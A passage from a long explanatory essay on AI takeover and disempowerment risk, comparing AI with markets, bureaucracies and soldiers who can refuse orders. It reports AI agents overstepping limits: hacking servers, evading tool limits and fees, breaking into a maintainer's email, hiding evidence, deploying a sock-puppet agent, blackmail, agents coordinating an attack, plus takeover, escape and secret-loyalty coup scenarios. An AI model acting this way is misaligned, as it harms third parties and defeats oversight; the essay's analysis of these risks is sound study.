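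The second part concerns AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that seeks influence has a reason to score well because people give more work to systems that perform. Testers who favour systems that seem honest will also favour dishonest systems that are good at seeming honest. Christiano compared influence-seeking systems to companies obsessed with growth, which tend to spread unless something suppresses them. He said he did not know how often training would produce such systems. If they did become common, a war or a large cyberattack could set off many failures at once. People would be unable to rebuild as they can after an ordinary crash, because the influence-seeking systems would still be running.

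In an interview with AXRP (2021), an AI safety podcast, Christiano argued that people could not simply undo the change once they had delegated the world's work to something like 100 billion AI workers, because they would have no other way to get the work done and the workers would be powerful enough to stop them.

### Christiano's warning of November 2026

In 2019 Christiano thought a sudden takeover by a single malicious AI was probably not how things would go wrong. But he added that if progress were fast enough, the same problems would arise inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world, and events would look more like that stereotypical takeover.

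By November 2026 Christiano thought progress might be that fast. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. A week later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1% (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026). He also saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless developers slowed down. Christiano had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking in a personal capacity, and his figures are one expert's judgement rather than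 the output of a model.

Häggström, who had criticised Chiang's essay eight years earlier, took the warning very seriously. His *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) describes the scenario as a swarm of AI agents that gains control of the company that built it, copies itself out and takes over the internet's infrastructure. The market plays a much smaller part in this story than in the 2019 one. Competition helps explain why companies hurry, but most of the later steps involve no buying, selling or hiring. The comparison with capitalism is therefore most useful if AI spreads through the economy over many years, and less useful the faster AI improves.

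### Why economies and states serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) have since developed the slow version more fully in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They first ask why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. One reason is deliberate control, such as voting, strikes and boycotts. The other, which they think may matter more, is that these systems cannot run without people. Like the staff behind many old safeguards, this dependence is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

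Companies make coffee for people because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. About 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI does people's work, the wages no longer go to them, and companies have less reason to make what people want.

People could lose influence without becoming poorer. If the economy grows tenfold while labour's share falls from 60% to 6%, workers as a group earn what they earned before but direct only a small part of what the economy does. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities. Wages are a poor warning sign, since in one simple model they rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

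States also need people, including soldiers and officials who will carry out orders. They depend on taxes from productive citizens, and on citizens who mostly obey the law without force, so they have reasons to educate the public and give it a say. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens. They tax them little, the citizens take less part in politics, and the rulers can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position.

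The oil example supports the mechanism but doesn't show that it is inevitable. Norway was already a democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it still is one. Strong institutions can evidently last, at least for some decades, after a government stops needing its citizens' taxes. But Norway still needs Norwegians to work in its hospitals, courts and army, so its example tests only part of the argument.

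### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may not follow the pattern many people expect from earlier technologies, which destroyed some jobs and created others. Past machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into more complex work, but AI may compete with people across nearly all cognitive work, including any new jobs that appear. The argument depends on this forecast, because workers would keep some bargaining power if there were still valuable work that people did better or that customers wanted people to do.

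Another objection is that governments can correct markets, for instance by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but citizens would then depend on the state for their living, and the state would no longer rely on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden". Owning shares may not protect people either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

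In the most detailed criticism, *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the scenario treats society as passive. Its feedback loops all make matters worse. People would probably fight back, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811–12 and as farm labourers did in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Hollywood's writers have already demanded rules on AI through their union. Jedlička also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI and protect workers in very different ways.

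Jedlička's criticism weakens the claim that disempowerment would be global and permanent more than it weakens the proposed mechanism. He grants that the direct effect of the machine-breakers was often short-lived, and a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. Resistance would therefore be most effective early, before AI can replace the people who resist. Kulveit and colleagues add that a country that holds back gives up growth and military strength. They too think people can still intervene, so they disagree with Jedlička mainly about how likely people are to do so in time.

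The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the argument, but writes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that other disasters could happen earlier and faster. He thinks gradual disempowerment would still threaten humanity if it survived them, and he knows of no good solution.

### What the market comparison keeps and loses

Unlike a story about an evil machine, the comparison with markets correctly allows for harm that nobody intends. A manager who dislikes replacing staff with AI may do it anyway because a competitor will. The comparison also allows for cases with no culprit to punish and no single event to prevent. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, and concludes that much of the risk management has to happen after companies have built the systems.

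Unlike a market, however, an AI agent can make plans. In his lectures Christiano described a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines AI models. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that an agent running Claude had posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a challenge. When the project's maintainers got in the way, it hid the evidence and set up a second agent, which posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable. The first agent also broke into a maintainer's email. Companies deceive people too, but only with the help of their employees. Price signals and competition cannot explain the agent's behaviour, and a regulator who looked only for bad incentives between companies would not find it.

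The comparison also makes it easy to overlook that markets have so far needed workers and customers. A company that ruined everyone would have nobody to staff its offices or buy its products, which limits the harm it can do. Chiang's comparison assumes this limit because every form of capitalism has had it. *Gradual Disempowerment* is about what happens if the limit disappears, and the history of capitalism gives little reason to think that would go well.

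### Antitrust, labour law or limits on AI

| View of the danger | Policies it supports | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Companies use AI to gain power over workers and customers | Antitrust, labour law, regulation of the industry | An AI system that deceives its own operator |
| Markets and states gradually stop needing people | Taxes on AI revenue, human oversight of critical decisions, tracking AI's share of the economy | Countries that ignore the rules and gain an advantage |
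| AI systems with their own goals take control | Better security at AI companies, a halt to improving training algorithms | Who benefits from the AI that already exists |

Some of these policies conflict. Breaking up a dominant company reduces its power over customers, but it can also create more competitors in a race to build stronger AI. Christiano says the companies should together stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which might take six to 12 months, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). Otherwise, if a company later paused for safety, an adversary could use its stolen models to get ahead. He thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. Competition authorities are usually suspicious when rivals agree to hold back their products,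 so a government that wanted both strong antitrust enforcement and a joint pause would have to write an exception into the law or order the pause itself.

There is more than one reason to protect labour. Chiang wants to do so for workers' sake. In a passage from his 2023 essay quoted by Pixel Envy, he urges everyone to be a Luddite and to care more about economic justice than about private wealth. Kulveit and colleagues argue that keeping people in important jobs also keeps companies and governments dependent on them. They suggest taxing AI revenue to subsidise human work, but expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a rule costs, the more a company gains by evading it, and a country that enforces the rule alone may lose the work to one that does not.

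## Language models as a new kind of market or bureaucracy

Chiang compared AI with capitalism because he thought both pursue one goal ruthlessly. Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, class large language models with markets, bureaucracies and electoral democracy because all of them reduce what millions of people know to something a stranger can use. These models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn statistical patterns from an enormous amount of text and use them to produce more.

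Farrell and Shalizi made this case in *Behold the AI shoggoth* (2023), published in The Economist. Shoggoths are shapeless monsters in a horror novel by H.P. Lovecraft that rebel against the alien race they serve. People who worried about AI had adopted a drawing of a shoggoth behind a smiling mask to represent the chatbot. Farrell and Shalizi replied that people have lived among shoggoths for centuries, because markets and bureaucracies are also too vast for anyone to understand and can crush people without meaning to. In a longer version, *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023), Farrell wrote that language models would not rise up against people "any more (or any less)" than those older systems already had.

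The idea is older than chatbots. Some technologists expect a Singularity, a moment when machines become more intelligent than people and ordinary history ends. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell quotes a 2010 blog post in which Shalizi wrote that the Singularity had already happened and was called the industrial revolution. Farrell and Shalizi wrote a 2025 article in *Science*, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans. In May 2026 Farrell and Shalizi followed it with a long essay on what happens when government offices start to use such models.

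### What a price, a grade and a chatbot's answer leave out

In the mechanism Farrell and colleagues propose, many people each hold a little knowledge that nobody could gather in one place. A system compresses this knowledge into a simple summary. Strangers then coordinate by acting on the summary without knowing the details, and whatever it left out can hurt some of them. The researchers call such summaries "lossy", a computing term for compression that cannot be reversed, as when a small copy of a photograph no longer contains the original's detail.

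| Summary | What it lets strangers do | What it leaves out | Who may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price of a battery | A carmaker can buy it without knowing how anyone mines lithium | Harm to outsiders, such as carbon emissions | People who suffer the harm |
| An official grade of wheat | A buyer can order grain without inspecting it | Differences in quality within a grade | Farmers whose grain is better than the grade requires |
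| A language model's draft of a job application | An applicant can follow conventions he never learned | Unusual cases, and the names of earlier letter writers | People with unusual careers, and the unpaid authors of the text |

The wheat grades, from nineteenth-century Chicago, show how losing information can shift money from one person to another. Suppose a bushel that scores at least 60 out of 100 for quality sells for $1.00, and anything lower sells for $0.80. One farmer's wheat scores 78 and his neighbour's scores 45, so the owner of the grain elevator, who buys and stores their crops, pays $1.80 for a bushel of each. He mixes them into wheat that scores 61.5 and sells the two bushels for $1.00 each. His extra 20 cents comes from quality that the first farmer supplied and the grade did not record. Farmers in the region felt cheated by this kind of mixing but struggled to explain what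 was wrong with a system that looked purely technical.

A language model leaves things out for a different reason. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), Shalizi explains that a model has to respond to prompts that never appeared in its training text, so it learns which differences between contexts to ignore and treats similar contexts as the same. It therefore works less well on situations that are rare or new than on those that are common in the text.

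Language models can overlook unusual cases, which is a serious weakness in a government office. Suppose 10,000 people comment on a proposed rule, and ten of them report a danger that nobody else had thought of. A summary could represent the other 9,990 comments fairly and still miss the most useful ones. An official who meets an odd case can use it to improve the rule, whereas a model may fit the case into a familiar pattern without indicating any uncertainty. Copying a model makes the problem worse, because every office that runs it has the same blind spots, whereas a clerk's blind spot affects only the people at one counter.

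The older problem can still be severe. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvest, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Farrell and Shalizi suspect that officials who rely on models trained to avoid awkward subjects could develop similar blind spots.

### Why they call it a category error

In the 2026 essay, Farrell and Shalizi not only liken language models to markets but also call it "a category error" to expect that such models will develop into agents with motives of their own. *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro*, a sympathetic response in the magazine Compact, quotes the passage. A category error means treating something as a kind of thing it could never be, as when someone asks what the number seven weighs.

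The argument for this starts from training, which adjusts a model until it reproduces the patterns of human text. When a user tells the model to behave like an agent, it produces the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent, which Shalizi says is different from being one. People can also test their beliefs against the world and invent new goals. According to Farrell and colleagues, a language model only samples text and has no conception of truth, which is why it makes up facts. They attribute the illusion of a mind to people's existing habit of talking about markets and states as if they were persons.

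Shalizi put the point most bluntly, writing that language models have no goals even in the sense that a thermostat has one, and that worrying about them becoming uncontrollable makes about as much sense as having nightmares about library card catalogues going feral.

The Science article more cautiously accepted that an artificial system could in principle have the abilities of an intelligent agent, since human brains do. But it argued that all artificial systems were still very far from having them, and that making language models larger would not change this. So its disagreement with people who fear a takeover was partly about what a language model is and partly about what developers would build next.

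A thermostat has a goal in the sense that it measures the temperature, compares it with a setting, turns the heating on or off and measures again. A language model on its own produces some text and stops. But developers turn models into AI agents by connecting them to a harness, which is ordinary software that carries out the model's commands and reports the results. An agent that writes a program can run it, read the error messages and keep changing the code until it works. That loop has a goal in the same sense as the thermostat, even if the model inside it has none. Developers also reward models for completing tasks, so the models' behaviour no longer comes only from imitating text.

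### What Claude did on real websites

In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
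- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House and judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. One of the cases was an invented tip to the police, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*.

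Anthropic considered these cases much less serious than others it had already reported. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

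The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the internet and gave it the task of retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That figure doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the task was to hack and the testers had switched off the safeguards against hacking.

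These incidents are strong evidence against the comparison with a card catalogue, because a card catalogue doesn't look for ways to avoid a fee. They are weaker evidence that Claude has goals of its own. In the hacking tests, people set the goal and the model chose methods nobody had authorised. Anthropic's diagnosis in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) fits this reading, since it blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, as well as poor operational security.

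### Agents as storybooks that act

In October 2026, Farrell and Shalizi responded to the news about agents with an essay in The Economist, which they later republished as *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*. They accept that agents solve major open problems in mathematics and break into other people's websites, and that this is far more than a parrot could do, but they reject the idea that agents are a new kind of mind.

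Their new comparison is with oral poetry. In the 1930s the scholars Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded illiterate singers in Yugoslavia who could perform epics lasting many hours. The singers built a new version at each performance from stock characters, phrases and scenes, rather than reciting memorised words. On this view, a language model has learned the formulas of nearly everything people have written, including mathematics and computer code. Farrell explains in *Agentic AI is myth set in motion* (2026) that the harness then lets the model act out a story, because each command produces a result that becomes the next part of the story.

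Farrell and Shalizi also use this idea to explain how agents go wrong. A model plays roles, and because it has learned to play villains as well as helpful assistants, it can switch from one to the other. When a version of Claude tried to blackmail people, Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. Their other example is an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent seemed to realise what it was taking part in and paused, but rejoined when another agent sent the message "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

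The storybook account explains where an agent's behaviour comes from, but it doesn't limit what the agent will do. If a model plays a burglar for ten hours on real computers, its victims lose as much as they would if it wanted to rob them. A threat model for loss of control requires only a system that keeps steering towards a harmful outcome and works around attempts to stop it, whether or not the system has beliefs or desires. Shalizi's 2010 post allows for this, since it describes markets and bureaucracies as having an implacable "drive" to expand but no purpose. If a market can have such a drive without a mind, an AI agent can too.

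The two accounts make different predictions. An agent that is only playing a role should change its behavior when the cues change, as the agent in the Hugging Face attack did. An agent with settled goals should pursue the same result under different instructions, and should hide this when it expects people to object. Farrell and Shalizi also cite research that found models become less coherent the longer they reason, which would make a long plot harder to carry out. But the Fermat project showed that teams of agents can already pursue one goal for days when they have a shared record and a program that checks each step.

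The remedy depends partly on which account is right. If stories cause the trouble, developers can change the training text and avoid prompts that invite the model to play a villain. If an agent has settled goals, the same changes may only teach it to sound harmless. Cutting off web access, as Anthropic did for its internal evaluations, helps in both cases because it limits what the agent can reach.

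### Which dangers the comparison explains

Suppose a welfare office uses a model to summarise claims. The model misdescribes an unusual claim, a clerk trusts the summary, the office refuses payment, and the claimant cannot find out why. Each step has a counterpart in older bureaucracies, so their remedies apply, including written reasons and appeals to a person who reads the whole file. But the claimant may find it harder to get reasons from a model. Farrell points out that people can usually follow the paper trail of an ordinary decision, but nobody can easily trace how training text and later adjustments produced a particular answer.

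The comparison also helps show who gains power. Owners of large models can profit from text that other people wrote, much as the elevator owner profited from quality he had not paid for. Anyone who has studied publishers and writers will recognise this conflict, but it can't be seen in the science behind the models. Unlike a buyer, whose boycott affects a product's price straight away, a writer who objects to a model has usually lost any influence over it, because training is over.

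Farrell and Shalizi have used the comparison most directly against plans to replace officials with AI. Soon after Donald Trump won his second election, one of them asked a person close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the US government, whether firing many experts would endanger national security. The person replied that artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2026, so the government would have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway.

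Their best reply does not depend on how capable AI becomes. Officials have to choose between goals that no common scale can measure. The Work Projects Administration, a US jobs agency during the Depression, had to weigh reviving the economy against immediate help for the unemployed. A more capable system could predict the effects of each choice more accurately, but the choice itself would remain political. Their view that a model cannot handle the unexpected is less secure, since it rests on how today's systems learn. (Officials also restrain their rulers by refusing orders, which is a separate reason to keep them.)

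The comparison is much less useful for a system that pursues a goal its operators did not choose. Markets, bureaucracies and companies act only through people, but an agent that gets past a restriction, hides the evidence and copies itself to another server needs no human help. Appeals and written reasons would not prevent any of those steps, and a policymaker who had only this comparison would have no reason to check whether anyone can still switch the system off.

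Readers have mostly wanted to add to the theory rather than refute it. The Compact response explains the technology industry's belief in superhuman machines using Karl Marx's idea of commodity fetishism, in which a relation between people looks like an independent thing. Like Chiang's talk of projection, this explains a belief without showing that it is false. In *A more interesting upside of AI*, the literary scholar Ted Underwood observes that enthusiasts think the term "cultural technology" deflates AI. He thinks they are wrong to be disappointed, because language and writing gave people far more power over the planet than individual intelligence did. Farrell and colleagues likewise wrote that their comparison implies a larger potential impact for AI.

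### Public research and new institutions

Earlier information systems became tolerable because people built institutions around them, such as editors, peer review and libel law for print, and deposit insurance, securities regulators and election law for markets and democracies. All of these needed repeated revision. Farrell and colleagues, who list these examples, don't specify an equivalent for AI. They ask engineers and social scientists to work out together who gains and who loses from each system. They also suggest technical experiments, such as having models with different perspectives debate each other, so that a single average view does not crowd out the rest.

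That work needs researchers who are not paid by AI companies. Farrell, Gopnik and Evans object in *The Research We Need to Understand A.I. Is Falling Apart* that the Trump administration has cut federal funding for the social sciences while private money for some AI-related work has soared. Many social scientists have left universities for AI companies, where research may put the companies' ambitions ahead of the public's interests. The three writers want social science on AI that starts from the public interest.

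But funding alone would not have let outside researchers find the incidents of 2026. Anthropic found its four cases of unauthorised access by searching its own transcripts, and its first search missed one. Public research on agents would need a right to see such records as well as funding to study them.

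## Officials and soldiers who can refuse, and AI in their place

A ministry that replaced its officials with AI could keep its name, its forms and its chain of command. Comparing AI with a bureaucracy or an army therefore makes it easy to forget that both have always acted through people. The sociologist Max Weber, who wrote the classic account of bureaucracy in the early twentieth century, likened a modern administration to a machine. In a 1919 lecture he said that an official may object to an order he thinks wrong, but that if his superior insists, the official's honour lies in carrying it out as if he agreed with it.

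Weber also saw that rulers depend on the bureaucracy. Their staff obey partly for pay and status and partly because they think the ruler has a right to command. Trained officials also know far more about their work than the politician in charge of them. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) cites Weber and treats the partial independence of officials as a structural feature of modern government rather than a by-product of its complexity.

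### How staff limit a ruler

Harry Truman predicted in 1952 that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders as president and "nothing will happen". The law professor Alan Rozenshtein quotes this in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025). He argues that the real limits on presidents have been practical, because nearly three million federal employees can delay an order, misread it or not know what the president wants.

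Limited manpower also makes the law more lenient in practice. Prosecutors can't pursue every offence, so they choose the serious ones, and Congress has set harsh penalties on the assumption that only those would be prosecuted. If AI detected and punished every violation, the law would be much harsher than legislators intended.

Staff can also defect or talk to journalists. O'Keefe and colleagues say that scandals such as the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison and the mass collection of US phone records came to light only because insiders spoke up. An AI system built to protect government secrets would not speak up by default.

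Variety among people makes it more likely that someone will refuse. Suppose a plot needs 20 officers, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Real officers influence one another, so the true chance is lower. But 20 copies of one AI model would almost always make the same decision, so the chance that any of them refuses would stay close to 10%.

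### The Berlin Wall and the Soviet false alarm

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives two examples of refusal in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026). He says the Berlin Wall fell because border guards refused to shoot, and that a Soviet officer averted a nuclear war by refusing to alert his superiors, though both accounts are more heroic than the historical record.

On 9 November 1989 Günter Schabowski, a member of East Germany's ruling Politburo, announced new travel rules that he had barely read. He said they took effect immediately, although the government had planned to release the news the next morning. The historian Hans-Hermann Hertle explains in *The Fall of the Berlin Wall* that crowds went to the border crossings, where the guards had no orders. At the Bornholmer Strasse crossing, the guards first let a few people out and stamped their papers invalid, without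 telling them that this took away their citizenship. At 11:30 pm, fearing for their own lives, the guards stopped all checks and raised the barriers.

The senior officer there, Harald Jäger, had been loyal to the regime for 25 years, according to the historian Mary Elise Sarotte. He asked his superiors for guidance and received none, Kucharz (2009) reports in *The Man Who Opened the Berlin Wall*. A review of Sarotte's book in *War on the Rocks* adds that he was expecting the results of cancer tests the next day and that an insult made him snap.

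A month earlier, on 9 October, heavily armed forces had given way to 70,000 peaceful demonstrators in Leipzig. The state had used violence against protesters days before, but Hertle writes in *The Fall of the Wall* that this time too many people took to the streets. The fear, confusion and small numbers of its forces limited the regime at least as much as their conscience did. An AI system in charge of the barrier would not have feared for its life, and could have kept the crossing shut until new orders came.

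The Soviet case is about judgement more than disobedience. On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at an early-warning station when its computers reported five American missiles. He decided it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more. In later interviews he said that he had phoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. Nobody had ordered him to launch anything, and nobody knows whether Soviet leaders would have retaliated if he had confirmed the attack. An AI system could make the same judgement if it were designed to check whether a signal was plausible rather than pass on every alarm as genuine.

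### When staff obey

People often carry out terrible orders. East German guards shot a man dead at the Wall in February 1989, nine months before they opened it. American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed Vietnamese villagers at My Lai in 1968, and the public learned of it only the following year. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion offered to excuse men who did not feel able to shoot the Jews of the Polish village of Józefów. The historian Christopher Browning found that only about a dozen of roughly 500 men accepted at first, and the battalion killed about 1,500 people that day.

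Officials who have the discretion to spare a stranger can also use it to favor friends or ask for bribes. Rozenshtein accepts that automated enforcement could treat identical cases the same way, and he expects AI to make public services faster and less biased. But he still asks whether the friction that staff create is "a feature, not a bug".

These cases show that human staff are an unreliable safeguard. But a ruler can't know in advance who will refuse, so he must pay his soldiers, keep them loyal and avoid orders that might split them. He would have much less reason to do any of this with an army of obedient machines.

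### Surveillance without watchers

Patel estimates what a government could do without hiring more people. The US government can already buy much of the data that people share with banks, phone companies and email providers, but it has never had enough staff to examine it all. Patel assumes that the country has 100 million surveillance cameras and that an AI model looks at one frame from each every ten seconds.

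- Each camera supplies about 3.15 million frames a year.
- At 1,000 tokens a frame (tokens are the small units into which a model divides its input), that makes 3.15 billion tokens.
- At 10 cents per million tokens, the cost is $315 per camera.
- For 100 million cameras, it is $31.5 billion a year, which Patel rounds to $30 billion.

Doing this with people would be far harder. If one person could follow 50 screens, the government would need to staff two million posts. Filling each post around the clock would take 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, so the government would have to hire 8.4 million watchers, nearly three times the current federal workforce. Many of them would have friends or relatives under surveillance, and some would tell others about the work.

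The $30 billion covers only running the model on the images. The government would also have to get access to the cameras, many of which are privately owned, and pay to transmit and store the pictures. The cameras would supply 864 billion frames a day, so a false alarm on one frame in a million would produce 864,000 false alarms daily. People would have to follow these up, so manpower would still limit arrests even after it no longer limited observation.

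Patel expects the price of a given level of AI ability to fall tenfold each year, which would cut the bill from $30 billion to about $300 million in two years. His conclusion doesn't depend on that forecast, since $30 billion is already less than half a percent of US federal spending. He thinks political norms would then be the only obstacle left, and he wants new laws against this use of AI.

### Seizing a state without an army of supporters

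Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine a more extreme possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Their argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who seizes a state needs help from soldiers, police and officials, and fails if enough of them refuse.
2. Once AI systems can do these people's jobs, a leader can replace them and no longer needs their support.
3. A small group could gain control of the systems in several ways. A head of government could demand AI that obeys him alone. Someone at an AI company could train in a secret loyalty, so that military robots pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable systems to themselves, and use them for strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design.
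4. A handful of people, or even one person, could therefore take over an established democracy.

They propose that AI developers enforce rules against such misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most capable models with several independent groups. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI and supervise developers more closely. Governments would buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, because a hidden loyalty in one company's model would probably be absent from a competitor's.

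The second step would take time, during which people could still resist. A leader has to replace his soldiers before he can do without them, and they may notice. By April 2026 a US government inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI in the executive branch, of which 1,818 were in operation or on trial, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. Those totals don't show how many systems can act without an official's approval, which would be a better measure of the danger.

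Two of the safeguards may also conflict, because a supplier's rules against misuse are less effective if the government can switch to another supplier with looser rules. Patel expects that freely available models will match today's best within about a year, so that even a joint refusal by the leading companies would not last.

Commenters discussing the report on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how a human coup would affect the risk of AI itself taking over. If AI systems seized a country for someone and then handed over power as instructed, that would be some evidence that they were under control. But one commenter argued that an attempted coup would make it very easy for AI systems to take power for themselves, because the plotters would have to trust the systems and could not easily use people to supervise them. This seems right, particularly about supervision, since the staff a plotter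 removes because they might refuse are also the people who could have switched the AI off.

### Building AI that refuses unlawful orders

If people's refusals protect the public, developers could try to build refusal into the systems that replace them. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in government and other high-stakes work should refuse both unlawful orders and unlawful ways of carrying out lawful ones. It uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to their bosses but not bound by the law. Such an agent does not fear prison and obeys the law only to keep its boss out of trouble, so it has no reason to refuse to commit a crime that nobody will discover.

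One of their examples concerns a prisoner who will lose his sight without daily medicine. A warden forges a doctor's note to stop the treatment, and the prisoner is permanently harmed. Under US law he can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages on the warden's behalf. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same, he cannot sue it, because it is not a legal person. The staff who withheld the medicine were deceived, and in this example the state is immune from lawsuits. The prisoner therefore loses both his remedy and the deterrent that might have protected him.

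To close this gap, O'Keefe and colleagues propose imposing legal duties directly on AI agents and barring agents from certain government jobs unless they can be shown to follow the law. They prefer law to a developer's moral values because elected legislatures make laws and courts can settle disputes about what they mean. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, seeks a precedent in Spanish law for giving an entity legal duties without full legal personhood.

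More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. Few of them disputed that the threat of lawsuits would deter a government's AI agents less than it deters its employees. But O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, record several objections:

- Rigid obedience to every law could be oppressive, much like perfect enforcement of traffic rules.
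- Someone has to decide whether the agent follows a law's wording or its purpose.
- An overcautious weapon could refuse to fire at a lawful target and endanger the soldiers relying on it.
- Holding the agent responsible could draw attention away from its developer.

Another weakness is that governments influence what the law means. After 2001 the US National Security Agency collected records of nearly every American phone call under a power to collect records "relevant" to an investigation. Secret court orders approved this for years, and an AI agent that deferred to those orders would have helped collect the records. At Bornholmer Strasse, a system that strictly followed East German law would have kept the barrier down, because the crowd lacked the visas that the new rules required. Law-following AI would be useful against a ruler who breaks good laws, but much less useful against one who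 makes bad laws or interprets laws badly.

### Is refusal a loss of control?

Patel wants AI systems to have their own moral sense too, and he admits that this sounds like what people fear from AI. In his words, "one person's virtue is another person's misalignment". A general may think he has already lost control of an army whose machines can reject his orders. The 2026 quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon was partly about who may set such limits. Patel would let companies write different sets of values and users choose between them, because he distrusts any government that would dictate those values.

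An AI agent can refuse an order without resisting correction. If it refuses openly, explains why and lets people switch it off or retrain it, they lose its help but keep control of it. If it pretends to comply, sabotages the operation or copies itself to another server, they begin to lose control. Leaking falls between these cases, since an agent that secretly decides whom to tell is hard to supervise. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could instead report certain abuses to Congress automatically, under rules Congress could set in advance.

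This distinction answers part of the general's objection, but it leaves a trade-off, because making an AI system easier to correct also makes it easier for a ruler to remove its refusals. A president can't retrain thousands of officers overnight, but one change to a model could alter every copy. Built-in refusal therefore protects the public only if the ruler can't change the model unilaterally, for example because a court or legislature must approve the change.

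### Which dangers grow when the staff are gone

| Threat model | What human staff contribute | Effect of replacing them with obedient AI |
|---|---|---|
| A leader seizes power illegally | Soldiers and officials may refuse | Removes the main obstacle |
| A state watches its whole population | Watchers are scarce and may leak | Makes constant observation affordable |
| A state orders an atrocity | Some refuse, many obey, and a few may expose it | Weakens a safeguard that often fails |
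| A false alarm starts a war | An officer may doubt the signal | Depends on how the system weighs evidence |
| An AI system escapes control | Staff may notice and switch it off | Leaves fewer people able to intervene |

Replacing officials and soldiers with AI makes the most difference to illegal seizures of power, because earlier plotters needed large numbers of willing people and had no substitute for them. The rarity of coups in established democracies is therefore weak evidence about the risk of one in a democracy whose army and civil service run on AI. It is better evidence about the risk under a government that uses AI only to draft letters or summarise files. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a slower version of the same change, in which states stop needing their citizens' work and taxes.

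A government could keep much of the safeguard without keeping all its staff, because refusal is most valuable from a small number of people, such as those who command troops, approve arrests or run prisons. But they would need enough time and information to understand what they were approving, and the power to stop it. Rozenshtein warns that requirements for human approval can turn into rubber-stamping. An official who has to approve a thousand AI decisions an hour has less than four seconds for each.

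## AI systems as employees: the principal-agent problem

Most employers worry less about open refusal, which they can see, than about people who accept a task and then quietly do it badly or do something else. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. The principal, such as an employer or a patient, relies on an agent, such as a worker or a dentist, who has interests of his own and knows more about the work than she does. A patient can't easily tell whether her dentist recommends a filling because she needs it or because he charges for it.

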